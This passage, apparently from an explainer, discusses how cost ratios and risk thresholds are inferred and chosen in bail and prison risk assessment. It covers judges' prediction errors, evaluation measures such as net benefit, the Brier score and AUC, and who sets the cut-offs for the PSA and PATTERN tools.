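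The judges' decisions did not appear to follow a single risk threshold. They released nearly half of the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and more than half of those released missed court. Treating these releases as evidence of a threshold would imply one above 50% and a cost ratio below 1:1, but judges also detained many people with far lower scores. The extra people whom strict judges jailed came from all levels of predicted risk, rather than being the next riskiest after those jailed by lenient judges.

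The judges may have cared about outcomes that the algorithm was not predicting, a problem Kleinberg and colleagues call "omitted payoffs bias". A judge who releases an unreliable shoplifter and jails a punctual man accused of beating his wife has ranked them wrongly by their risk of missing court, but perhaps correctly by their risk of violence. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked other outcomes and found that the algorithm's decisions would have reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and that the city could have made these gains while reducing racial disparities. These checks address the most obvious alternatives, but they don't rule out that judges cared about things the records leave out, such as whether a defendant has children at home.

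The comparison also pools the judges' decisions. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, notes that this assumes all judges share the same values, apply them to all kinds of defendant, and learn equally useful information in court. If one judge is more reluctant to jail defendants than another, the gap between their combined decisions and a single algorithm's partly reflects their disagreement.

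### A test that needs no cost ratio

Rambachan's method, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2024, examines one judge at a time and lets each have a different ratio. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) applied it to the same New York records in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, a report for the University of Chicago Crime Lab. The results first appeared in a 2021 version of that report. Ludwig also co-wrote Kleinberg's study of those records.

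The test looks for judges who release a riskier group of people while jailing a safer one. Lenient judges' decisions make this possible by setting an upper limit on how risky the people jailed by stricter judges can have been. Suppose a lenient judge sees 100 defendants with short records and releases 90, of whom 18 miss court. Even if the other 10 would all have missed court, the total would be at most 28. A strict judge sees 100 similar defendants and releases 60, of whom 12 miss court. At most 16 (28 minus 12) of this judge's 40 detainees would have missed court, or 40%.

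The strict judge also releases some people with longer records, and 50% of them miss court. A judge with accurate forecasts and one threshold could not have made both decisions, because jailing the first group implies a threshold of at most 40% and releasing the second implies one of at least 50%. By releasing some of the first group and jailing an equal number of the second, the judge would have had fewer missed court dates and fewer needless detentions. Private information can't explain the pattern, because the figures describe the people the judge jailed and released after learning it.

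If only 35% of the released people with longer records had missed court, the judge would have passed the test. The threshold would then be between 35% and 40%, which corresponds to a revealed cost ratio between 1.5:1 and 1.9:1. Without data from the lenient judge, a researcher would know only that the threshold is at least 35%, so any ratio up to 1.9:1 would fit. Records of the defendants a judge released therefore give a maximum for that judge's ratio but no minimum.

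The test assumes that some facts about a defendant affect only the judge's forecast and not how much the judge minds each type of error. Otherwise the strict judge could have one threshold for people with short records and a higher one for people with long records. Rambachan proves that if every recorded fact can change the judge's values, a researcher can find values that explain almost any set of decisions. Rambachan and Ludwig therefore tried several assumptions about which facts matter. They tested the 25 judges who decided the most cases, 243,118 in total.

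| Facts that may change how a judge weighs the errors | Judges who failed the test | After correcting for testing 25 judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

Rambachan and Ludwig conclude that at least five of these 25 judges (20%) made systematic mistakes in predicting missed court dates. These judges distinguished too little between low-risk and high-risk defendants. Each one's clearest error concerned either the safest or the riskiest fifth of defendants, and for most of them it concerned Black defendants. When the researchers tested only decisions about defendants between those two groups, they found no systematic mistakes by any judge.

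When the researchers counted rearrests as well as missed court dates, at least 64% of judges failed the test. That figure is harder to interpret because New York judges were supposed to base these decisions on the risk of a missed court date, so a judge who followed the rules and ignored the risk of rearrest could fail this version. When the researchers let judges weigh missed dates, non-violent crime and violent crime separately, the figure was again at least 20%.

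Unrecorded facts can still make the test's results wrong if they affect both the forecast and how the judge weighs the harms of detention and release. A single parent without childcare may be more likely to miss court, and jailing that parent may also do more harm. A judge who releases such parents for their children's sake knowingly accepts a higher risk, but the test would count this as a forecasting mistake.

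### What the test leaves unknown about values

Rambachan and Ludwig report which judges failed the test but do not report any judge's cost ratio. No single ratio fits the decisions of the judges who failed. For those who passed, the method gives a range of ratios, which describes the judge's values only if the forecasts were accurate.

Suppose a judge with a 3:1 ratio consistently perceives half the true risk, so that a defendant with a 40% risk seems to have a 20% risk, and one with a 20% risk seems to have a 10% risk. The judge ranks everyone correctly and passes the test. But the judge's 25% threshold corresponds to a true risk of 50%, so a researcher would infer a ratio of 1:1 and overstate threefold how much the judge minds jail relative to a missed court date. To detect this, a researcher would have to ask the judge for probabilities, and the answers could depend on the scale, as they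 did with the Oregon students.

Averaging over judges or defendants creates another problem, because thresholds may differ between judges and between groups of defendants. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) estimated that about two-thirds of the gap between the release rates of white and Black defendants in New York City remained after they allowed for differences in risk, and they found evidence of racial bias among judges. If a judge releases white defendants at risks up to 40% and Black defendants only up to 25%, the judge's implied cost ratios are 1.5:1 and 3:1. A single ratio calculated from all the judge's cases would fall somewhere between the two and would not describe how the judge treated either group.

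The cost ratio would still matter if forecasts improved. Rambachan and Ludwig simulated replacing the judges who had made prediction mistakes with a statistical rule. When they set the cost of a needless detention between 0.3 and 0.8, the rule did no better than the judges or did worse. If the costs of the two errors add up to 1, as they do in Rambachan's method, that range covers ratios of mistaken release to needless detention from 2.3:1 down to 1:4. Replacing the judges only for the safest and riskiest defendants, where they had made their mistakes, never did worse than the judges in Rambachan's estimates and sometimes did up to 20% better. These calculations use cautious, worst-case estimates and describe New York City before the state changed its bail law in 2019.

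### When the ratio measures blame

Even a judge who forecasts perfectly may detain people at a risk threshold that has little to do with the harm to defendants and victims. When a released defendant commits a murder, reporters can name the judge, but a needless detention leaves no record of the error. Judges who want to keep their jobs therefore have a reason to treat an offence by a released defendant as worse than they believe it is.

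Suppose a judge thinks a crime is four times as bad as a detention, which would justify detaining people at a 25% risk. If fear of blame makes each crime by a released defendant count two and a half times as much to the judge, the threshold falls to 10%. A researcher would then infer that the judge considers a crime ten times as bad as a detention. Stevenson and Mayson suspect that judges discount the suffering of the accused, but a judge who gave it full weight and feared blame could make the same decisions. The 26 judges who chose a 26% class for civil commitment were answering a survey, so they had no such blame to fear.

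Albright built a model in which blame is the only cost a judge faces. A judge can require money for release or let the defendant go without paying. If the judge requires money, the defendant stays in jail with probability $\Pr(d)$, which costs the judge $c_d$. If the judge doesn't, the defendant misses court or is rearrested with probability $\Pr(m)$, which costs the judge $c_m$. A defendant who pays and then misses court costs the judge nothing, since the judge was visibly strict. The judge therefore requires money when

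$$\Pr(m) > \Pr(d)\,\frac{c_d}{c_m}$$

If everyone who had to pay stayed in jail, the threshold would be $c_d/c_m$, which is $D/V$ from the fuller cost table with the judge's costs in place of everyone else's. If only half stayed in jail, the threshold would be half as high. The model is deliberately extreme, since many judges surely care about defendants and victims, but it gives a prediction that Albright could test. If a recommendation to release shields judges from blame, $c_m$ should fall for the cases it applies to, and judges should release more of those people even if the recommendation adds no information about risk.

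A change in Kentucky law came close to that experiment. Judges there made first bail decisions by phone in a few minutes, and court staff could tell them whether a defendant's risk level was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law recommended release without payment for people at low or moderate risk, but the way staff calculated risk did not change. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

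Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the law. Decisions not to require money rose by 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. Some of that rise may have come from the law's requirement that judges consider the risk level, though Albright estimated that they had already done so in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, Albright estimated the effect of the recommendation itself at 30 to 40% for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Decisions not to require money also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, whom judges could probably have recognised as low risk without a formula.

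The state's cut-off was much higher than the judges' own decisions implied. Before the law, judges released 32% of defendants without requiring money, while the new law recommended this for 90%. Scores ran from 0 to 24, and the recommendation applied to scores below 14. A cut-off of about 4 would have matched the judges' existing practice. The two cut-offs imply very different cost ratios for the same scores, and after the law the judges' decisions moved only part of the way towards the recommendation.

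Fear of blame is a plausible explanation for the change, but other explanations also fit the Kentucky results. Judges may have thought that elected legislators were entitled to decide how much risk to accept, and adjusted their own values. Some may have found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. In each case, the revealed ratio changed without any new information about defendants or jail. Albright also cites a finding that judges become harsher after police arrest an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime, which is hard to explain as a considered change of values. A researcher would measure a higher ratio for those judges in the month after a notorious arrest than in a quiet month.

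### How far recommendations move judges elsewhere

Other evidence suggests that recommendations can have large effects, though the effects vary. Albright cites research on sentencing guidelines in which clerical mistakes made recommendations too high or too low and changed the sentences. When US Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed release recommendations from its tool, its release rate fell by 50%, although the agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time.

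A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges differed greatly in how closely they followed the tools. This finding and Albright's could both be right about Kentucky, because Albright measured whether judges required money bail, and some of the people who no longer had to pay would have paid and gone home anyway. Judges also continued to override the recommendation often.

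In the Utah field experiment, judges imposed cash bail against the PSA's advice 6.6 percentage points less often when they could see it. This shift was smaller than Kentucky's, though the Utah judges received the scores and the advice together, so the experiment can't show whether they responded to better information or to advice that protected them from blame. In Hell Gate's *NYC Judges Have a Tool to Help Them Rule on Pretrial Detention*, Joanna Weill of the Data Collaborative for Justice described a study which found that New York judges were more likely to ignore a recommendation to release when the defendant was Black. If recommendations do protect judges from blame, judges use that protection less often for Black defendants.

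Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, examine a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which one judge saw PSA scores only for even-numbered cases. The usual analysis of such trials assumes that the score in one case doesn't affect the judge's decision in another. But a judge who wants to treat everyone consistently may ignore scores that appear in only half the cases, and might rely on them if they appeared in all.

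Raji and Liu also model judges who stop responding to a tool because it flags too many people or because they see it make mistakes. The choice of cut-off could therefore change how closely judges follow the tool, and so the cost ratio a researcher infers from their decisions. Someone who considers a missed offence far worse than a needless detention would want a very low cut-off, but in these models that could produce so many flags that the judge starts to ignore them. Raji and Liu tested the idea by simulation, using data from the existing trial, so their results show what could go wrong in such trials but don't measure how judges behave. A court could test the idea with real judges by randomly assigning some to see scores in every case and others to see them in only a few.

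## Choosing and evaluating when the costs are not agreed

A county that can't get a reliable cost ratio from its officials or judges can still choose a cut-off, because many ratios lead to the same cut-off. It can also compare two tools without settling the ratio. These methods still make an assumption about costs, usually a weaker one than an exact ratio, and it is sometimes easy to miss.

### A menu of steps

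The county can show officials what each lower cut-off would change and let them decide where to stop. For the invented county of 1,000 people, the steps are:

| Lower the cut-off to | Extra people detained | Extra offences prevented | Detentions per offence prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| 30% | 80 | 24 | 3.3 |
| 20% | 180 | 36 | 5 |
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 10 |
| 5% (everyone) | 400 | 20 | 20 |

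An official who would detain five people to prevent one offence, but not ten, stops lowering the cut-off at 20%. The official can make this choice without naming a cost ratio or knowing that it fits any ratio from 4:1 to 9:1. Officials should judge each step down in the cut-off rather than the totals, which include detentions they would have approved at a higher cut-off.

The menu's figures are accurate only if the risk scores are. If true risks are four-fifths of what the tool shows, the step to 20% takes 6.25 detentions per offence prevented instead of 5, and an official whose limit is six should stop at 30%. The menu also treats all offences alike. If 6 of the 36 offences prevented in that step were assaults and 30 were thefts, it would take 30 detentions to prevent one assault and five thefts, and some officials who accepted "five per offence" would refuse. The county can add columns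 for the type of offence and the length of the jail stay without deciding how to weigh them.

The table's layout could also influence the answer, because the 20% row is the middle of five and people without a firm view may pick the middle, as the judges in the civil commitment survey may have done. Showing some officials a table with fewer rows would test this.

### Agreeing on a range

People who can't agree on a cost ratio may still agree on a range for it. Suppose the county's prosecutor, public defender and sheriff all accept that a missed offence is between 5 and 8 times as bad as a needless detention. The 20% cut-off is best throughout that range, so they can choose it without agreeing on an exact ratio.

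If they could agree only that the ratio is between 3 and 8, the best cut-off would be 30% for ratios below 4 and 20% for ratios above it. They would all still detain the 120 people with a risk of 30% or more and release the 700 with a risk of 10% or less, so they would disagree only about the 180 people with a 20% risk. The county could give those people longer hearings, or supervise them, instead of trying to settle the ratio.

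A wide range of cost assumptions settles far fewer decisions. If the county's offences were all serious assaults and each detention lasted a month, the respondent at the 75th percentile in Stevenson and Mayson's jail survey would detain at a 17% risk and so hold 300 people. The respondent at the 25th percentile would hold nobody, and the one at the 90th would hold all 1,000. The middle half of respondents would agree only on releasing the 700 people at low risk.

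When the range doesn't settle the matter, a mediator might look for the compromise that nobody thinks is very bad. Suppose people accept that preventing an offence is worth between 2.5 and 8 needless detentions. Detaining the 180 people adds 144 needless detentions and prevents 36 offences. Someone who uses 2.5 thinks that detaining them does net harm equal to 54 needless detentions. Someone who uses 8 thinks that releasing them does net harm equal to 144. The mediator would detain them because 54 is less than 144.

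But the mediator could also measure the complaints in missed offences. The person at 2.5 counts 54 needless detentions as 21.6 missed offences, and the person at 8 counts 144 as 18, so releasing the 180 people now looks like the better compromise. Because the two people disagree about the exchange rate between the harms, a mediator who picks one harm as the unit favours one of them.

### Comparing two tools

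Suppose a vendor offers the county a simpler tool that gives 600 of the same 1,000 people a score of 5% and the other 400 a score of 25%. Both scores are calibrated, so the new tool also predicts 130 offences.

If the jail has a fixed number of places and the county will fill them all, it can choose between the tools without a cost ratio. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices*, give the algebra. Let $K$ be the number of people detained, $P$ the number who would offend if released, and $TP$ the number of those whom the county detains. There are $K-TP$ needless detentions and $P-TP$ missed offences, so at a cost ratio of $R$ the total harm is

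$$(K-TP) + R\,(P-TP) = K + RP - (1+R)\,TP$$

Only $TP$ differs between the tools, so the better one is whichever finds more future offenders, whatever $R$ is. With 300 places, the present tool would find 80 and the new one 75. With 400, the present tool would find 90 and the new one 100. The county therefore needs to know the number of places. The algebra does not cover whether the county would want to fill them.

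If the number of places is not fixed, the county can use net benefit, a measure from medical research. It is calculated at a chosen threshold $p_t$ for a group of $n$ people:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

The last fraction converts false positives into the same unit as true positives. At a cost ratio of 6:1, the threshold is one in seven, or 14%, and the fraction is 1/6. With the current tool, the county would detain 300 people per 1,000 arrests, of whom 80 would have offended and 220 would not. The tool's net benefit is $0.080 - 0.220/6 = 0.043$. Using it is therefore as good as preventing 43 offences per 1,000 arrests with no needless detentions.

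A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds and compares it with treating everyone and treating no one. These are some of its values for the county, per 1,000 arrests:

| Cost ratio | Threshold | Release everyone | Detain everyone | Present tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1 | 25% | 0 | −160 | 19 | 0 |
| 6:1 | 14% | 0 | −15 | 43 | 50 |
| 9:1 | 10% | 0 | 33 | 56 | 67 |

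The new tool is better at every ratio between 4:1 and 19:1, and the present tool is better between 1:1 and 4:1. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) recommends a model only if it has the highest net benefit at all reasonable thresholds. Under this rule, officials who accept ratios from 5:1 to 8:1 should buy the new tool, while those who accept 3:1 to 8:1 can't say which tool is better without narrowing the range.

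A decision curve can also show that a tool is worse than using no tool. At the Philadelphia officials' 10:1 cost ratio, the murder model had a net benefit of about −2 per 1,000 people in the test data, which is another way to express Seed's objection.

Researchers sometimes misuse the curve to choose a threshold. In the table, the present tool's net benefit rises from 19 to 56 as its threshold falls, but this is no reason to adopt a 10% threshold. Each row describes people with different priorities, and net benefit is higher in the 9:1 row because those people mind needless detentions less. Vickers and colleagues call choosing a threshold this way a "frequent and fundamental" mistake and say that investigators must first work out the reasonable range of thresholds from the harms, then compare the models within it.

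For the same reason, averaging down a column has no clear meaning. Net benefit counts each correct detention as 1 at every threshold, but people who think jail is worse should value a correct detention less. Someone who thinks a detention does a quarter as much harm as the crime should value a correct detention at three-quarters of a prevented crime, and someone who thinks it does a tenth as much should value it at nine-tenths. Flores and colleagues make this point about prostate cancer patients who agree on the value of survival but disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment are.

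### Averaging over every threshold

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 for an offence and 0 for none. Lower scores are better. The score is also an average of harm over every possible threshold, so it implicitly depends on assumptions about costs.

Suppose the harm of a crime is 1 and the harm of a detention is $c$, so that the best threshold is also $c$. If a defendant scores 30% and would not offend, a court detains him needlessly whenever $c$ is below 0.3, and the avoidable harm is $c$. Averaged over all values of $c$ from 0 to 1, this is $0.3^2/2 = 0.045$. If he would offend, a court releases him mistakenly whenever $c$ is above 0.3. The avoidable harm is then $1-c$, the harm of the crime less the harm of the detention that would have prevented it, and the average is $0.7^2/2 = 0.245$. Each average is half the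 squared error of the score, so the Brier score is twice the average avoidable harm.

The Brier score is an average that gives every threshold equal weight, which is itself an assumption about costs. Half the weight goes to thresholds above 50%, where a needless detention is worse than a missed offence. In the county, the present tool looks better because its Brier score is 0.1016, against 0.1035 for the new one. The new tool does better at thresholds from 5% to 20%, and the present tool does better from 20% to 50%. The present tool gets the better score mainly because its range is twice as wide, and that range counts even if nobody in the county holds a view of the costs that falls in it.

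Log loss, another common score, gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, where one type of error counts as far worse than the other. The two tools have nearly the same log loss, about 0.344. Accuracy uses only the 50% threshold.

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, showed how the wrong weights can mislead. In their example, 20% of patients have cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. Missing it leads to a recurrence, while the operation to remove the nodes is fairly harmless. A sensitive test detects 95% of these cancers and correctly clears half of the other patients. A specific test detects half of the cancers and correctly clears 95% of the other patients. The Brier score, where lower is better, favoured the specific test, at 0.14 against 0.41. Net benefit favoured the sensitive test, at 0.169 against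 0.098, using a 5% threshold that treats a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as a needless operation.

Assel and colleagues object to using the Brier score to decide which test doctors should adopt. They don't reject the score altogether, and they have used it themselves in the early stages of building models.

Flores and colleagues reply that researchers can keep the Brier score if they average over plausible thresholds only. They choose a lowest and a highest plausible threshold, $a$ and $b$, and move every risk score outside this range to the nearer limit. If the range is 10% to 20%, a risk score of 50% becomes 20%, because every court with a threshold in that range would detain a defendant at either score. Researchers then calculate the Brier score, subtract the Brier score of a perfect forecast under the same limits, and divide by $b-a$.

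For the county, over thresholds from 10% to 20%, this clipped Brier score is 0.151 for the present tool and 0.141 for the new one. The ranking reverses, which agrees with net benefit. It also reverses for the two cancer tests, with the sensitive test scoring 0.12 and the specific one about 0.18 over thresholds from 5% to 20%.

Flores and colleagues also tried to reproduce the rest of the 2017 comparison, with less convincing results. In their version, a model labelled well calibrated has a worse Brier score than one that underestimates risk, although both rank patients identically. A calibrated model can't have the worse score when the rankings are identical, so one of the labels or settings is probably wrong. This problem does not affect the figures for the two cancer tests.

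Flores and colleagues' other example uses real data on breast cancer. Medical guidelines disagree about how high a woman's risk should be before doctors offer her the preventive drug tamoxifen, with suggested thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. These thresholds imply that a missed cancer is between 32 and 59 times as bad as needless treatment, so even this narrow range covers quite different views. They trained one model to concentrate on the 2% threshold. Its overall Brier score was much worse than those of three other models (0.0415 against 0.0263), but its clipped score was about 18% better.

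A court that chooses a model this way would need a separate range of thresholds and a separate comparison for each decision the model informs. For example, it might use one pretrial tool to decide both who gets text-message reminders, for which a low threshold is sensible, and who goes to jail. A tool that is best at thresholds near 2% could be poor at thresholds near 50%.

The clipped score also gives equal weight to every threshold within the range. The *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) instead has experts name the most plausible threshold and reduces the weights on either side of it. Flores and colleagues object that the experts must then also say how quickly the weights fall, which is hard to do or defend. Equal weights are simpler but not neutral, because spreading the weight evenly over cost ratios instead of thresholds would give more weight to the views of people who mind missed offences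 most.

Most researchers use neither method. Flores and colleagues had a language model read 2,610 papers from the 2024 conferences of ICML (machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability in computing) and CHIL (health). Among papers that sorted cases into two classes, 56% at ICML and 61% at FAccT reported accuracy, and 79% at CHIL reported the area under the curve. Fewer than 15% reported scores such as the Brier score or log loss. The researchers checked only a handful by hand, and a paper can report accuracy without recommending that anyone act on it. Still, FAccT researchers study the harms of automated decisions, and most of their papers that sorted cases into two classes reported accuracy, which counts a wrongful detention and a wrongful release as equally bad.

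### What the area under the curve assumes

Hand (2009) argued in *Measuring classifier performance* that people who use the area under the curve (AUC) to judge how good a tool's decisions will be are applying different costs to different tools. Many people see AUC as a way to avoid choosing a cost ratio, because it measures only how well a tool ranks people. Hand acknowledged that it appears objective and requires no subjective input from the user.

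For calibrated scores and a base rate of $\pi$, Hand's result is

$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \frac{\text{average harm}}{2\pi(1-\pi)}$$

The AUC is based on harm averaged over thresholds, as the Brier score is, but it weights each threshold by the share of people who receive that score. The present tool gives 40% of the county's defendants a score of 5%, so 40% of the weight goes to the view that a missed offence is 19 times as bad as a needless detention. Another 30% goes to 9:1, 18% to 4:1, and the remaining 12% to 2.33:1 and 1:1. The average harm is 0.0619, which gives an AUC of 0.73. For the new tool, 60% of the weight goes to 19:1 and 40% to 3:1, and the AUC is 0.71.

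The present tool therefore has the higher AUC, but the comparison applies a different set of priorities to each tool, and nobody in the county chose either set. Officials who accept a range of 5 to 8 would be better off with the new tool. *Forks Over Knives* (2020), a paper on inconsistent predictions in criminal justice, warns that AUC comparisons can mislead in this way when each tool is better at different thresholds.

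Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that Hand's result depends on assuming that people always use the best threshold for their costs. They show that AUC also measures average harm when people ignore costs and set the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen person. Every cost then gets equal weight whichever tool is used, so the tools are compared on the same basis. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) extend this by matching each measure to a way of choosing thresholds. They advise picking the measure that fits what the user will know when making decisions.

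This reply shows that AUC can be coherent, but it assumes an unusual court. Setting the threshold at a random defendant's score means detaining a random share of defendants, with 5% as likely as 95%. Flores and colleagues accept AUC in roughly this situation, where capacity determines how many people are flagged and varies from place to place. A jail with between 100 and 300 beds would do better to compare how many future offenders each tool finds when it flags 100 to 300 people.

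Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses the same distribution of costs for every tool, with most of the weight near a 50% threshold. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) reports that defenders of AUC regard this distribution as unnatural. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) proposed a different default that depends on the base rate, so it has the same weakness as Youden's index. Hand's criticism of AUC still holds despite these problems, since a user of the H-measure can at least see the assumption about costs and change it.

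Researchers who validate pretrial tools commonly call an AUC of 0.64 to 0.70 "good" and anything from 0.71 "excellent", according to the R Street Institute's *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes*. Both of the county's tools would be rated excellent. But the share of flags that are correct can vary widely among tools with the same rating, depending on how many defendants would offend. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* estimates that, at an AUC of about 0.70, roughly 70% of flags are correct when half of all defendants would offend, 25% when a tenth would, and 10% when 3% would.

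### A decision curve for violence

Decision curves are widely used in medicine but seem to be very rare for pretrial or reoffending tools. The closest example comes from psychiatry. Whiting, Mallett and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing violence risk in first-episode psychosis*, tested a tool called OxMIV on the records of 1,145 people assessed by psychosis services in two English counties. Within a year, 131 of them (11%) were violent.

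The tool, built on Swedish records, initially predicted less than a fifth of the violence that occurred. Its AUC was 0.75 both before and after the researchers corrected the underprediction, so checking AUC alone would not have revealed the problem. Across thresholds from 5% to 35%, the corrected tool had a higher net benefit than treating everyone, treating no one or following the clinicians' judgements. At a 10% threshold, the study's figures imply a net benefit of about 48 per 1,000 people for the tool, 34 for the clinicians and 16 for treating everyone.

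The researchers thought a range of 5% to 35% (cost ratios from 19:1 to about 2:1) was sensible for a non-harmful intervention, such as extra help from a mental health team. Jail needs a different range, because the median respondent in the jail survey would require certainty of a serious assault to justify a month's detention. A tool could have the highest net benefit at every threshold from 5% to 35% and still give most of those respondents no reason to detain anyone.

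## Who sets the cut-off and who answers for it

Net benefit and decision curves help only if someone has the job of choosing the cut-off. With most tools, several people share that job. A developer sets some of the numbers, a local committee sets others, and the judge who signs the order may have set none of them.

### From developer to judge

The PSA is a good example to trace through this chain because its point values and many of the local rules built on it are public.

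| Who | What they decide | What leaves a record | Whom a defendant could question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The outcome to predict, the features, the points and the cut-off for the violence flag | The published points table | The developer, who takes no part in the case |
| Validation researcher | Which cases to study and what counts as a failure | A report, sometimes years later | An expert witness, if the defence can pay for one |
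| Local policy committee | What follows from each score, and which charges count as violent | The matrix, and minutes if anyone keeps them | The members, if they meet in public |
| Whoever sets up the software | How the matrix goes into the system | Settings and version history | Probably nobody |
| Pretrial officer | Which entries in a person's record count | The score sheet | The officer or the judge, about a factual error |
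| Judge | Release, conditions or detention | The order, with reasons where the law requires them | The judge, then an appeal court |

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed the PSA in 2013, and the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures now manages it. The first places to use the tool had a framework that matched each combination of scores and charges to a recommended decision. Arnold Ventures replaced that framework in 2018 with a matrix that covers only the conditions of release. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* advises courts that still use the old framework to drop it, mainly because most people with high scores still come to court and stay out of trouble, and because the law allows detention only after a hearing with strong protections. It also advises against raising the release level automatically for serious charges, and against colouring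 any part of the grid orange or red, which could needlessly worry judges.

New Jersey's 2024 framework still recommends against release at some scores and raises the recommendation for some charges. The developers no longer support either practice, so the state's judiciary has to defend both on its own.

Validation researchers supply the failure rates that turn a score into a probability, but they don't choose the cut-off. *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) used a sample of 4,570 cases from June 2018 to December 2021, according to the researchers' employer, Policy Research Associates. Courts had decided all of those cases before the report came out in January 2025. If such a study finds that people at some score fail less often than the committee had assumed, the committee still has to decide whether to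 change the cut-off.

The committee usually includes judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police, and staff from the jail, the courts and victim services, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research. That list leaves out people who have been through pretrial detention, though the newer guidance says that community members should help write the matrix. Members choose a release level for each box of the matrix with a typical person in mind. They don't yet know their local failure rates, so the guide suggests that they start from the rates in the places where the tool was developed, where people with the lowest scores succeeded about 90% of the time. A committee that starts from those rates may not learn for years which cost ratios its matrix implies.

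The committee can also move people across a cut-off without changing it. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research tells each jurisdiction to decide its own list of violent offences. If a county adds an offence to the list, some people charged with it gain enough points for the violence flag, even though the threshold is still 4 points. Jurisdictions also choose what the flag does. In the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, it raises a defendant one level on a five-level risk scale. In New Jersey, it can lead to a recommendation against release.

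The *PSA Scoring App* then calculates the scores, looks up the local matrix and prepares the report for the court. If someone enters one box of the matrix wrongly, every defendant in that box gets the wrong level, and a judge who sees only the report has no reason to suspect an error. A defence lawyer could catch it by checking the result against the committee's matrix, if the county has published it.

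The pretrial officer's work is easier to challenge because the defendant knows the facts. The Arizona Judicial Branch's *PSA Scoring Manual* (2022) requires officers to use the same definitions as the researchers who built the tool, so a defendant can argue that a missed hearing doesn't meet the definition, and a judge can check whether it does.

The judge is the only person involved in the decision who must face the defendant. In federal cases, a judge who orders detention must also give written findings and reasons, and the defendant can appeal. But the appeal is about whether this defendant should be in jail. A defendant may accept every entry on the score sheet and object only to the cut-off, but the committee that set it is not in the courtroom.

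### The federal prison tool

Cut-offs in the federal prison system are easier to trace because it has a single decision-maker at the top. The First Step Act of 2018 required the Attorney General to develop a tool to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending, and the Justice Department released that tool, PATTERN, in July 2019. It produces one score for any reoffending and another for violent reoffending. Each score puts the prisoner in a minimum, low, medium or high risk category, and the higher of the two categories counts.

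The cut-off between low and medium risk matters most. Prisoners earn time credits for taking part in approved programmes, and those at minimum or low risk can use the credits to move early to supervised release or to custody outside prison. Prisoners at these two levels can also earn 15 days of credit for every 30 days of programmes, while others earn 10.

In January 2020 the Attorney General approved changes to the First Step Act risk assessment tool that drew on comments from the public, interest groups and an independent review committee (Federal Bureau of Prisons, 2020). The Department dropped age at first arrest from the tool because critics thought it widened racial gaps. It described the cut-offs as multiples of the average reoffending rate. But the consultants who reviewed the tool found that these multiples had changed between versions while the share of prisoners in each risk category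 had stayed about the same. In a footnote to the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), they concluded that the shares appeared to have determined the multiples. If they are right, officials first decided how many prisoners should count as low risk and then fitted the published formula to that decision.

The consultants also found mistakes in how the prisons applied the tool. The scoring manual contained misprints in some points and in two of the cut-offs for men, and the Bureau reassessed 1,745 people as a result. When the Bureau's researchers used a computer to rescore everyone in custody in November 2020, more than 20% received a different risk level from the one staff had recorded by hand. The Bureau automated the scoring in June 2021.

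By January 2022, the U.S. Department of Justice's options for reducing racial bias in the tool included moving the cut-offs (NPR, 2022). Attorney General Merrick Garland ordered the change that April, effective 7 May. The highest score classed as low risk rose from 32 to 39 for men and from 34 to 38 for women. The cut-offs for violent reoffending did not change. The Department's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022) gives three reasons for the change: to let more people earn and use time credits, to reduce racial disparities between the categories, and to keep protecting public safety.

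| Men at minimum or low risk | Old cut-offs | New cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 44.0% | 55.2% |
| White | 55.7% | 65.2% |
| Black | 31.7% | 43.1% |
| Hispanic | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| Native American | 21.7% | 33.8% |

The Department's public account of its cut-off is unusually full, and readers can check it. The Department reports that the ratio of white to Black men's shares would fall from 1.76 to 1.42, but its percentages give a new ratio of 1.51. For Native American men, it reports a new ratio of 1.70, but the percentages give 1.93. The gaps would still narrow, but by less than the Department reports.

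The account is weaker on safety. The Department points out that men in the two lower categories have an average reoffending rate of 28.1%, but that average includes the minimum-risk men, whom the change in eligibility did not affect. The change helped men with scores from 33 to 39, for whom the report gives no separate rate. If risk rises with the score, their rate is between the new low category's average of 32.7% and the medium category's 62.9%.

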